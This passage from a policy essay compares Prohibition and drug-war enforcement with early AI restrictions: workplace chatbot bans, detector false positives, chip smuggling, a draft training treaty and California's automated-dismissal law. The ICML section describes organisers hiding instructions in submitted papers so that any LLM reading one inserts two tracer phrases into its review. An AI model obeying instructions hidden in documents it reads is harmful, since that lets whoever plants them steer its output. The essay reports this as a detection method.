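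Police kept their search powers but had fewer occasions to use them, as happened after cannabis legalisation. An Oregon officer who found half a gram of heroin could write a citation but could not arrest anyone for it, and so could not carry out the search that normally follows an arrest. Officers could still investigate dealers with informers, wiretaps and searches.

The black market continued in both places because users still had to buy from illegal sellers. Oregon's users no longer risked jail for possession, but their dealers did not have to label fentanyl or measure its strength. Sellers still faced prison, so they charged a risk premium and had the same reasons to bribe officials. Neither reform was designed to change this. Research on the reforms has mostly measured drug use, health and arrests, and has not estimated corruption.

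The laws' legitimacy depended on more than how harshly they treated users. Prohibition lost support partly because agents searched homes and shot people, while Measure 110 lost support partly because police seemed unable to deal with drug use in plain view. Most of the people who turned against Measure 110 could do so without knowing what their neighbours took at home.

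## Hidden use, false accusations and smuggled chips under early AI restrictions

No national government has yet enforced a broad limit on AI delegation. But employers, universities and scientific conferences have banned particular uses of AI, an Italian regulator briefly forced ChatGPT out of the country, and the United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips. These rules are only a few years old and most are not criminal laws, but they offer the first direct evidence of how people respond to limits on AI.

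### Banned AI tools at work

Companies that ban public chatbots usually want to stop employees from pasting confidential information into them. The research company Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in North America, Asia, Europe, the Middle East and Africa between March and May 2025. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that 69 percent of the leaders' organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

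The 69 percent figure measures suspicion, not use. A security chief with a hunch counts the same as one with proof of hundreds of violations, and a company with one offender among 10,000 employees could be included.

Surveys that ask employees about their own conduct come closer to measuring hidden use. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study with 48,340 respondents, in which roughly half of employees reported using AI in ways that broke their organisation's rules. Over half said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its output as their own. In another Gartner survey, described in Computer Weekly's *How GenAI is breaking traditional cyber security awareness tactics*, 36 percent of employees had downloaded or used unapproved AI tools on work devices.

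People who fear dismissal may deny breaking a rule even in an anonymous survey, so these figures could be too low. But some people hide AI use that their employer allows, and others do not know the rules. Kim and colleagues mention a study in which workers preferred a commercial AI tool to the approved ones and had inconsistent ideas of what their employer's policy required. If even a third of employees break the rules, an employer could hardly dismiss them all.

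Employers have some advantages over police. They own the work devices, can monitor them without a warrant and can discipline people without a trial. But an employee can do the same task on her own phone, and the finished memo may not reveal how she wrote it. Gomes notes that people can also run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on ordinary computers, leaving no record with a cloud provider. He argues that restrictions push people towards unsupervised tools unless they have a supervised alternative. That is plausible, but the Gartner survey he cites does not compare organisations that offered an approved tool with those that did not.

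Workers who break these bans do not need a black market, because the tools are legal and cost little or nothing. Nobody earns a risk premium for supplying them, and nobody has much reason to bribe a supervisor. Widespread violations suggest that the rules have weak legitimacy, although tight deadlines or ignorance of the rules could produce the same survey answers. The published figures do not show how much extra monitoring employers introduced or which employees they punished.

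### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

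This enforcement targeted the supplier and got results quickly because one identifiable company controlled the service and wanted to keep doing business in Europe. The order did not forbid Italians to use ChatGPT. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) found that Italians' use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose after the order took effect. They also compared the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers produced about 50 percent less in the first two working days, then recovered.

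Evasion may not explain the whole recovery, because other chatbots were still available and programmers could go back to working without one. The drop is uncertain too. In a 2024 paper using data on more than 36,000 programmers, the same economists found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks.

Italy punished no users, and the authority relied on powers it already had under data protection law. Evasion appeared within days, but four weeks was too short to show whether a lasting black market or corruption would have followed.

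### Whom AI-text detectors wrongly accuse

A university that forbids students to delegate essays to AI often has only the essay as evidence. Many teachers therefore use detectors, programs that estimate from the wording whether AI wrote a text. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which two thirds of American teachers used detectors regularly. Honest students risk a false positive, which occurs when a detector labels human writing as AI.

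Early detectors often made this mistake with people writing in a second language. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which detectors flagged as AI-generated more than half of the essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. The same detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The misclassified essays had low perplexity, which means a language model could easily predict each next word. People with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictable sentences. When the researchers had ChatGPT improve the essays' word choices, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

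The best commercial detectors now make far fewer mistakes. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found error rates close to zero for one of them, Pangram, while open-source detectors misclassified up to 78 percent of human texts. The research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on 495 passages that people had written before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*.

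A detector that makes no errors on 495 passages could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.6 percent. A larger test suggests that Pangram's rate is much lower. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a period when the web should have contained almost no AI writing. An open detector flagged 1,593 of the same pages.

A low average rate of false accusations can hide a higher rate among a small group, and researchers still disagree about whether AI detectors are biased against second-language writers. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a 2026 test in which sixteen detectors more often labelled essays by learners of English as AI. But *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) cites evidence that carefully developed detectors need not have this bias.

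False positive rates vary widely between AI-text detectors. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. One detector wrongly flagged all of them and another flagged almost none. When native speakers edited the manuscripts, one detector's false positive rate fell from 16.7 to 7.6 percent and another's rose from 25.2 to 31.6 percent. The study had no comparison group of native speakers and left out commercial detectors, so it is weak evidence about bias in the best products. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

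Evidence on other groups is thinner. Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a 2019 detector. It flagged 1.9 percent of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5 percent from general forums, a small but statistically significant difference. They could not verify who was autistic, and current detectors may behave differently. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 10 percent of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. Nobody checked whether the accusations were false, and the gap could come from which students teachers suspected as well as from the detectors.

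Detectors have more trouble with writing that is partly human and partly AI. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews of scientific papers. Pangram and GPTZero caught 98.3 and 95.8 percent of fully AI-written reviews and wrongly labelled 0 and 1 percent of fully human ones as AI. They also labelled 3.1 and 3.4 percent of human reviews as AI when a chatbot had only polished the language, which many conferences allow. A conference with 75,000 reviews and a 3 percent error rate could wrongly accuse 2,250 people.

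Institutions can reduce false accusations by acting only on clear verdicts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts were also counted as AI. Commercial detectors also lose accuracy on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth. Some institutions add other evidence. One section of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference rejected 178 papers in 2026, 18.4 percent of its submissions, for substantial AI use. Saha and colleagues report that the organisers also considered authors' declarations and patterns in their submissions.

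These rules have produced some of the five effects. A detector lets a university screen every essay without first suspecting anyone, much as if police could search every car with almost no effort. Students whose style resembles AI writing, or who use AI only to polish their English, are more likely to be falsely accused, while detectors are more likely to miss AI text that imitates a particular author. Enforcement is therefore selective even if no teacher intends it. A small market in tools that disguise AI writing has also appeared, and Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* warned that the resulting arms race could damage trust between students and teachers. None of these sources reports teachers taking bribes.

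### ICML's ban on AI in peer review

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in its field, enforced an explicit limit on delegation in 2026. Its peer reviewers read submitted papers and recommend which to accept. ICML assigned each reviewer of its main papers to one of two rules on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The strict rule banned their use, while the permissive rule let reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to judge the paper, for instance by asking for its weaknesses.

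Reviewers who strongly preferred the permissive rule did not have to work under the strict one. ICML's *LLM Policy* also warned that organisers could reject the papers of reviewers who broke the rule they were under.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid instructions in each paper telling any LLM that read it to include two particular phrases in its review. They used this method instead of relying on AI-text detectors. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a human reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. A person then checked every flagged review. The organisers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the strict rule at 1 in 10,000.

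They caught 506 reviewers who had used LLMs in 795 reviews. Of these, 398 were reviewing because they had submitted work themselves, and they had 497 papers rejected, about 2 percent of all submissions. Their co-authors lost the paper too, whether or not they had known about the review. The other 108 reviewers lost no papers this way because they were not reviewing on behalf of a submission.

The hidden phrases missed most violations. Kim and colleagues, some of whom had helped run ICML, later surveyed reviewers anonymously, excluding those already caught. Of the 732 respondents who had worked under the strict rule, 22.5 percent said they had used an LLM anyway. The organisers had caught just under 5 percent of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under that rule. If the survey is representative, they caught roughly one violator in six.

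The true share is probably lower. Only about 7 percent of eligible people completed the survey, and some violators may not have admitted what they did. In a sample of reviews of papers under the strict rule, Pangram classified about 48 percent as at least partly AI-written. Some of the flagged reviewers may have used only the spelling and grammar checkers the rule allowed.

Even so, a one-in-six risk would be much higher than American cannabis users' risk of arrest in 2010. Reviewers could also lose a paper that had taken months to write. Many broke the rules anyway, often blaming heavy workloads, lack of time and uncertainty about what was acceptable.

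The ban still reduced AI use. ICML randomly assigned some willing reviewers to either the strict rule or the permissive one. Pangram classified 48.2 percent of a sample of reviews from the strict group as human-written, compared with 35.4 percent from the permissive group. Among reviewers who had not used an LLM and explained why, 61.7 percent mentioned complying with the policy. Many reviewers evidently obeyed a rule they could have broken with little risk.

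The narrower limit was harder to enforce. Among reviewers under the permissive rule, 36.5 percent admitted at least one use that the rule explicitly forbade. Many of them had asked to use AI, so the two groups are not strictly comparable. But a reviewer who already has a chatbot open to polish a paragraph can easily ask it what is wrong with the paper, and no detector can tell from the final text whether a criticism originated with the reviewer or the chatbot.

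Papers had almost the same scores and chance of acceptance under both rules. This suggests that relaxing the ban did authors little immediate harm, although the experiment did not test whether the reviews were correct. It also could not measure the long-term effects of a whole field delegating its judgement, the kind of harm that a limit on delegation might aim to prevent.

ICML's hidden instructions resemble the decoys that police use when an offence has no complainant. The NeurIPS conference used the same method in 2026 and met objections, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). The computer scientist Sören Auer complained that the method treated reviewers as suspects. He had initially rejected one paper because he thought its authors had planted the instructions to cheat. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort and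 so was not a neutral judge, reported "overwhelming support" for it.

Widespread violations do not seem to have ended support for the rules. Kim and colleagues asked whether people would prefer a different policy if reviewers did not fully comply. Of the 723 who answered in their own words, 315 said their preference would stay the same, 29 said it would change, and the rest were unclear. Many thought any rule would be extremely hard to enforce. Some wanted a complete ban for that reason, while others thought unenforceable rules punished only honest reviewers.

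ICML's enforcement therefore involved covert surveillance and uneven punishment, and its effect on legitimacy is unclear. The published accounts mention no bribery or black market. Every reviewer already had easy access to a chatbot, so an illegal seller would have had nothing to supply.

### Smuggled AI chips

AI chips are physical goods that a few companies make, so governments can control them more easily than chatbot use. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. It later extended the controls to some less powerful chips that Nvidia, the leading designer, had developed for the Chinese market. The main aim is to slow the training of advanced models, because training takes very many chips, far more than inference (running a finished model).

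In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a smuggling network. According to Gomes, the network smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. The department's total includes attempted exports. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with an American server maker, alleging that servers worth at least $510 million had gone to China within a few weeks in 2025.

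Prosecutions cover only the smuggling that investigators find. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025), in a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At about $30,000 each, 140,000 chips would have cost $4.2 billion, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's $115 billion in worldwide data-centre revenue in roughly the same year. The $160 million in the December case would have bought only about 5,000 chips.

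Smuggling looks much larger when compared with China's legal supply. Analysts estimate that Nvidia legally sold China about a million H20 chips in 2024. An H100 can do nearly seven times as many calculations per second as an H20, so 140,000 smuggled H100s would have added almost as much raw training power as all the legal H20s, and 10,000 would have added about 7 percent as much. The comparison is rough, because some smuggled chips were less powerful than the H100 and the H20 compares better at inference. Smuggled chips also keep working for years, whereas bootleg liquor had to be replaced once people drank it.

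In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese sellers were charging about 50 percent more than American prices for servers with smuggled Nvidia chips, the newer B200s. Part of that markup covered transport and middlemen, so the risk premium was smaller, and far below the one on smuggled cocaine. A modest premium suggests that smugglers did not expect to lose many shipments or go to prison. It could also mean that buyers would not pay more because they had alternatives, such as renting computing power abroad or using Chinese chips.

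Gomes argues that export controls alone cannot prevent highly capable models from appearing, and cites DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025. But the controls may still have slowed China down. Chinese companies might have trained more models or served more customers if they could have bought as many chips as they wanted.

Of the five effects, a black market is the clearest in the chip trade. The two prosecutions targeted businesspeople and included no charges of bribing officials, so they offer no evidence of public corruption. They are also only weak evidence against it, because bribed officials would have had strong reason to let shipments pass unnoticed. In 2025 members of Congress proposed requiring chips to verify their location, which would extend monitoring to buyers who had done nothing wrong. American prosecutors mostly reached sellers and middlemen within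 their jurisdiction, while the final buyers in China were much harder to punish.

Changes in policy may also have weakened the controls' legitimacy. The smugglers in the December case had been selling Nvidia's H200 chips without a licence. On the day the Justice Department announced the case, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the same model to approved customers in China in return for a 25 percent share of the revenue.

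## What proposed limits on AI would require governments to watch

Different limits on AI would require officials to watch different groups. A limit on building advanced models would apply mainly to a few companies and the owners of large chip clusters. A duty to have a person review decisions about other people would apply to far more organisations, but the people affected would have a reason to complain. A limit on what people and firms delegate in their own affairs could apply to anyone with a computer, and nobody involved would want to report a breach.

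### Limits on training and chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that thinks superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, has produced one of the most detailed proposals for limiting AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the development of more capable AI, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that neither government was worried enough to agree to it.

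The draft treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require official approval for runs above 10^22, while smaller runs would need no approval. The ban on further training of existing models would start at 10^23. The 10^24 limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit.

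Governments would enforce these limits mainly by watching chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspectors. Individuals rarely own that many chips. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so the owner of a smaller, undeclared cluster would find it hard to break the main ban.

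Countries would have 120 days to find their large chip clusters and move them into declared facilities. They would update a register of the chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A developer planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would have to show officials its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Intelligence agencies and police would look for undeclared clusters by studying supply chains and electricity use and by encouraging whistleblowers. Smuggled chips would be especially hard to find because they often leave no reliable sales record.

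Monitoring the training of frontier models would be more like supervising the 49 industrial alcohol plants of the Prohibition era than finding home stills, because training one takes thousands of chips.

The treaty would leave people free to use existing models. A worker could still ask a chatbot to write a memo or make a decision for her. Officials would monitor the chips in large data centres to check that operators were running models and not training them. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually do this, but expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first.

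The treaty would also require governments to watch AI researchers. Better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same number of calculations, so the treaty would ban research aimed at more capable general AI. It would also ban research that would make verification harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Governments would interview them about their work and run whistleblower programmes. There are far fewer of them than drinkers or drug users, but a new algorithm can start as a conversation or a page of notes, which inspectors cannot count the way they count chips.

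Other supporters of a pause have proposed a similar limit. *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, reports some agreement that a successful pause would ban frontier models, for example those trained with more computing power than GPT-4. Smaller models and new uses would stay legal or go through a regulator.

### How a dangerous model would widen the monitoring

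Governments can leave inference alone only if the models people already have are safe enough. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) explains how a dangerous model would make the treaty he helped draft much harder to enforce. He counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, help build another model that could, or do either after someone modified it. Training such a model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it might take only a few. If eight were enough, the 10,000 chips that trained the model could run it in 1,250 separate places.

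Ordering the developer to delete the model would not solve the problem, because even an honest developer could not prove to a rival government that it had deleted every copy. The trained parameters, or weights, of the leading open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training creates many copies. Governments would therefore have to monitor how the developer used its chips and check that nobody was copying the weights to outside systems. If someone published or stole the weights, governments would have to find and monitor every cluster that could run the model, including those with only a few chips.

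Inspectors could look for forbidden tasks, such as designing biological weapons, which could mean examining what users had asked a model to do. They could instead check that chips ran only approved models. That might reveal less about users, but inspectors would still have to reach everyone who owned enough chips. Barnett thinks containment might be too difficult either way, so he wants governments to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model.

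To keep that option open, Barnett recommends that governments require location checks on new chips, as members of Congress proposed in 2025, and make chips stop working if the checks aren't done. He would also encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips, which would keep chips in fewer places. He concedes that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. He also assumes that no existing model is dangerous in his sense. If one already is, governments would have to monitor inference from the start.

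### Human review of decisions about other people

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which limits how employers delegate decisions to AI. The act, whose text appears in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), takes effect in July 2027. It forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or fire someone. Its definition of an automated system covers AI and simpler statistical tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation.

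If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must corroborate the result with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use a result that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds misleading. *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the example of software that reads timecards and labels an employee as chronically absent. If the reviewer finds she was on protected leave, the employer cannot use the software's result to punish her.

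Unlike a drug sale, an unlawful dismissal has a potential complainant. When the employer informs the employee of the decision, it must tell her in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the result. She can then ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. She can also complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, who can investigate, issue a citation or sue. Public prosecutors can sue too. Earlier drafts let workers sue for damages themselves, but legislators removed that provision, so she depends largely on officials to take up her case.

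The notice helps least when an employer hides its reliance on software, because that employer will not send one and the employee may never learn that software chose her. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out that the law does not define "primarily relies", so even an honest employer may be unsure whether to send a notice. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Officials therefore do not have to prove what a manager was thinking, but they do need evidence that the employer used the system.

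That evidence could come from software logs, emails or colleagues. The law does not specify how long employers must keep the material a reviewer consulted, or how thorough the review must be. A manager who spent ten seconds approving a dismissal could send the same notice as one who spent a day on it. An inspector could check how long reviews took and how often reviewers disagreed with the software, but only if the employer had kept those figures.

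The civil penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose a company fires 200 people without proper review and each dismissal counts as one violation. If officials detect one in ten violations, the company's expected penalty is $10,000, while two hours of review per person at $50 an hour would cost $20,000. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, which could make skipping the reviews far more expensive.

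The law does not cover hiring, so an applicant rejected by software has no claim under it. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the bill would have covered hiring, promotions and job assignments, protected independent contractors, and usually required employers to give notice before using a system. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses that used even harmless tools. The narrower law gives officials fewer decisions to check but protects fewer people.

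Another new California law bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Patients have a strong reason to complain about bad care, but they may struggle to detect this breach, because a doctor who signs whatever the software recommends can look the same to them as one who considered the recommendation and agreed.

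### Limits on people's own delegation

Neither the draft treaty nor California's employment law would stop a firm from letting AI choose its suppliers, or a person from letting it manage her savings. Kulveit and colleagues, who set out the gradual disempowerment argument, come closer. Their suggestions include requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI's autonomy in particular fields, and restricting its ownership of assets and participation in markets. A firm might then need a person to approve a large investment even if its owners, managers and customers were all content to let AI decide. The suggestions focus on critical decisions, so they would not obviously affect someone who let a chatbot plan her holiday.

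Some of these measures would be much easier to check than others. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest taxing revenue from AI, which a tax office could partly assess from company accounts. Public registers could help show who owned land or shares. But the main evidence of human oversight inside a firm would be the firm's own records. A signed approval form does not show that the signer read it, and there may be no equivalent of the fired employee to question it.

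California now has a small example of a limit on how professionals do their own work. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* reports that lawyers there cannot hand core legal work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI. The finished brief might not show whether a lawyer or an AI wrote it. Judges have often caught lawyers who relied on AI because their briefs cited cases that did not exist. But lawyers can avoid this by checking the citations, and better models should make fewer such mistakes. Clients could complain, but few of them watch their lawyers write.

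Governments could instead require AI companies to police their users. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can refuse requests and suspend accounts, but it has much less control over an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Developers usually attach terms of use, but Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that no developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce them. They doubt that such lawsuits would succeed, because copyright probably does not protect model weights and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. They would prefer legislators to ban harmful uses directly. Such a ban would cover people running downloaded models at home, but officials would still have to find out what those people were using the models for.

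There is also disagreement about whether governments should want these limits. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues, argues that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably acts in people's interests, could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. It also argues that if problems developed gradually, governments would have time to understand them and respond. Waiting would avoid a great deal of monitoring now, but if delegation kept spreading, a later limit would apply to conduct that had become much more common and would be harder to enforce.

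### Whether lasting restraint needs mass surveillance

Even a limit on training could lead to wider monitoring if it lasted long enough. Critics of a long pause argue that chips keep getting cheaper and that better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with fewer calculations. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. At that rate, governments would have to lower the treaty's limit from 16 H100s to one within three years to keep the same protection. Eventually they would have to watch home computers and suppress research that people now publish freely.

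In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how far such monitoring might go if a cheap technology let almost anyone cause mass destruction. In his thought experiment, which was about dangerous technology in general, everyone wore a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that alerted officials to suspicious behaviour. Critics of a long pause fear that governments would need something similar once people could train dangerous AI cheaply.

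Others reply that ordinary regulation has held back technologies for decades without a police state. American nuclear power capacity has been almost flat since 1990, partly because regulators could keep adding requirements. Many countries ban human cloning, and there is no verified case of a cloned person.

The nuclear comparison fits AI training reasonably well as long as training needs thousands of chips, because a large data centre, like a reactor, is expensive and hard to hide. But unlike reactor construction, training an AI to a given level of ability has become several times cheaper each year. Cloning needs far less equipment than a reactor, but few people want a clone, whereas companies and governments could gain enormously from better AI.

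How soon small clusters become a problem depends mainly on how fast algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the calculations needed for a given ability fall threefold each year, and Barnett cites estimates of up to sixtyfold. If governments kept lowering the limit at the same pace, it would fall from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years at the slower rate and about eight months at the faster one. If restrictions on research slowed progress to 1.2-fold a year, the same fall would take about 15 years.

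Scher and colleagues make this argument for restricting research. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Average rates also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current chatbots, alone cut the calculations needed by a factor of about seven. One comparable discovery, made in secret or in a country outside the treaty, could suddenly force governments to monitor much smaller clusters.

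Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor AI training. They answer that without a halt, perhaps one to ten people could control a superintelligence, which would be a greater threat to freedom. They also suggest safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries. This argument is much less persuasive to someone who doubts that superintelligence is near, because the monitoring would start at once whether or not the danger was real.

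Open-weight models could force governments to widen their monitoring sooner. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. If a company trained a dangerous model and kept it private, people might be able to download a comparable one about four months later. Governments that waited for the first dangerous model before acting would have roughly those four months to agree on a treaty, find the chips and prevent the release. After a release, they would have to monitor small clusters or accept that people would run the model on them. Nuclear regulators never faced this problem because reactors are physical equipment that can't be copied over the internet.

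The four-month lag applies to past releases, and developers could stop publishing their weights. A training limit adopted before anyone had built a dangerous model would also restrict both open and closed models, since training either kind requires large clusters.

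## Which effects would recur under limits on AI delegation

Bribery, smuggling and unequal punishment under Prohibition and the drug war had particular causes, and not every proposed AI rule would recreate them. Any forecast is an inference from the history of alcohol and drugs and from the few AI restrictions that already exist.

### Alcohol, drugs and AI delegation compared

| | Alcohol, 1920–33 | Illegal drugs | AI delegation |
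|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone complain? | Seldom, because buyer and seller both want the sale | Seldom, except about street dealing | Seldom about people's own tasks, more often about decisions that affect someone else |
| What physical trace remains? | Bottles, barrels, stills and vehicles | Packets, crops, laboratories and traces in the body | Almost none from a single task; chips and data centres from training |
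| What does another copy cost? | The full cost of making and moving another bottle | The cost of making and moving another dose, very low for fentanyl | Almost nothing to copy a model, plus computing power to run it |
| Who keeps records? | Permit holders, such as doctors and makers of industrial alcohol | Almost nobody in the illegal trade | Chatbot companies and employers, but often nobody if a person runs a downloaded model |
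| Why do people do it? | Pleasure, habit and addiction; profit for sellers | Pleasure, habit and addiction; profit for sellers | To save time and money, and to keep up with rivals |
| Does one person's compliance raise another's gain from cheating? | Not for drinkers, but sellers earn more when competitors quit | Not for users, but sellers earn more when competitors quit | Often, when firms, workers or students compete |

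In *Prohibition’s real lessons for drug policy*, published in the Los Angeles Times, former Obama administration drug policy adviser Kevin Sabet calls even the comparison between alcohol and drugs "almost useless for serious policy analysis". Prohibition never made drinking itself illegal, and in 1927 only 18 of the 48 states budgeted any money to enforce it. Alcohol also had a much longer history of widespread acceptance than illegal drugs.

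Sabet's points limit the lessons of each case. National Prohibition did not penalize drinking, so it is a better guide to rules aimed at AI companies, while the drug laws are a better guide to rules aimed at users. States also enforced Prohibition weakly, so its results are not evidence of what a more determined government would have achieved.

But the differences between the two bans make their shared effects more informative. Prohibition was enforced half-heartedly and the drug war filled prisons, yet both led to bribery and wider search powers. Weak enforcement and the special status of alcohol are therefore unlikely to explain those effects. A shared cause, such as customers who will not complain to the police, is more plausible. However, the American cases had the same constitution and similar police forces, so some effects could be weaker elsewhere.

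AI delegation has far more legitimate uses than narcotics do. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) argues that governments can regulate narcotic drugs as a class because they have so few socially desirable uses. People delegate tasks as different as translating a letter and choosing whom to dismiss, so a broad limit on AI would need many exemptions. Industrial alcohol was exempt under Prohibition and became a major source of illegal liquor. An exemption for translation could be abused in a similar way by someone who let AI write a whole letter and then claimed it had only translated it.

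### How competition rewards cheating

A firm that keeps paying people to make decisions gives its rivals a chance to undercut it by delegating to AI in secret. Drinking is different, because one person giving up whisky does not make it more enjoyable for a neighbour. Kulveit and colleagues base part of their forecast on the competitive pressure on firms, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that once AI sets the pace of business, firms need more AI to keep up.

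Suppose ten firms each manage 1,000 investment portfolios for a monthly fee of $100 per portfolio, and the law requires a person to approve every trade. Managing a portfolio costs $95 a month with human approval and $85 without it. If all ten firms obey, each earns $5,000 a month. If one cheats and charges $94, firms that obey cannot match its price without losing money. The cheater could win all 10,000 portfolios and earn $90,000 a month. If all ten cheat, competition might push the fee down to $86, so each would earn $1,000, while a firm that still obeyed would lose its customers. Cheating would thus add $85,000 to a firm's monthly profit if its rivals obey, but only $1,000 if they cheat too.

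Real customers would not all switch at once, but an AI-run firm could still grow quickly. Kulveit and colleagues note that it can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, whereas human experts need years of training. If officials had a 10 percent chance each month of catching the first firm to cheat, the fine for a month's cheating would have to exceed $850,000 to remove the gain.

Competition also gives rivals a reason to report the offence. The nine honest firms could complain without incriminating themselves, which a drug dealer who loses business to another dealer cannot easily do. They would still need evidence from inside the tenth firm. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests getting such evidence about secret AI projects by rewarding whistleblowers, as the US securities regulator does. The regulator pays them 10 to 30 percent of the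 penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards would not help if the firm moved to a country without the rule, a danger that *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) considers greater for AI developers than for physical industries.

### Wider police powers

Liquor and drug cases widened search powers because no victim brought evidence to the police, and courts often accepted the new ways police found it. Limits on AI training would recreate this problem mainly when someone trained a model in secret. Companies with declared data centres could have inspectors on site, as American nuclear power plants have had since 1978. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* doubts that a moratorium would be easy to enforce, but rules out Prohibition-style raids on companies.

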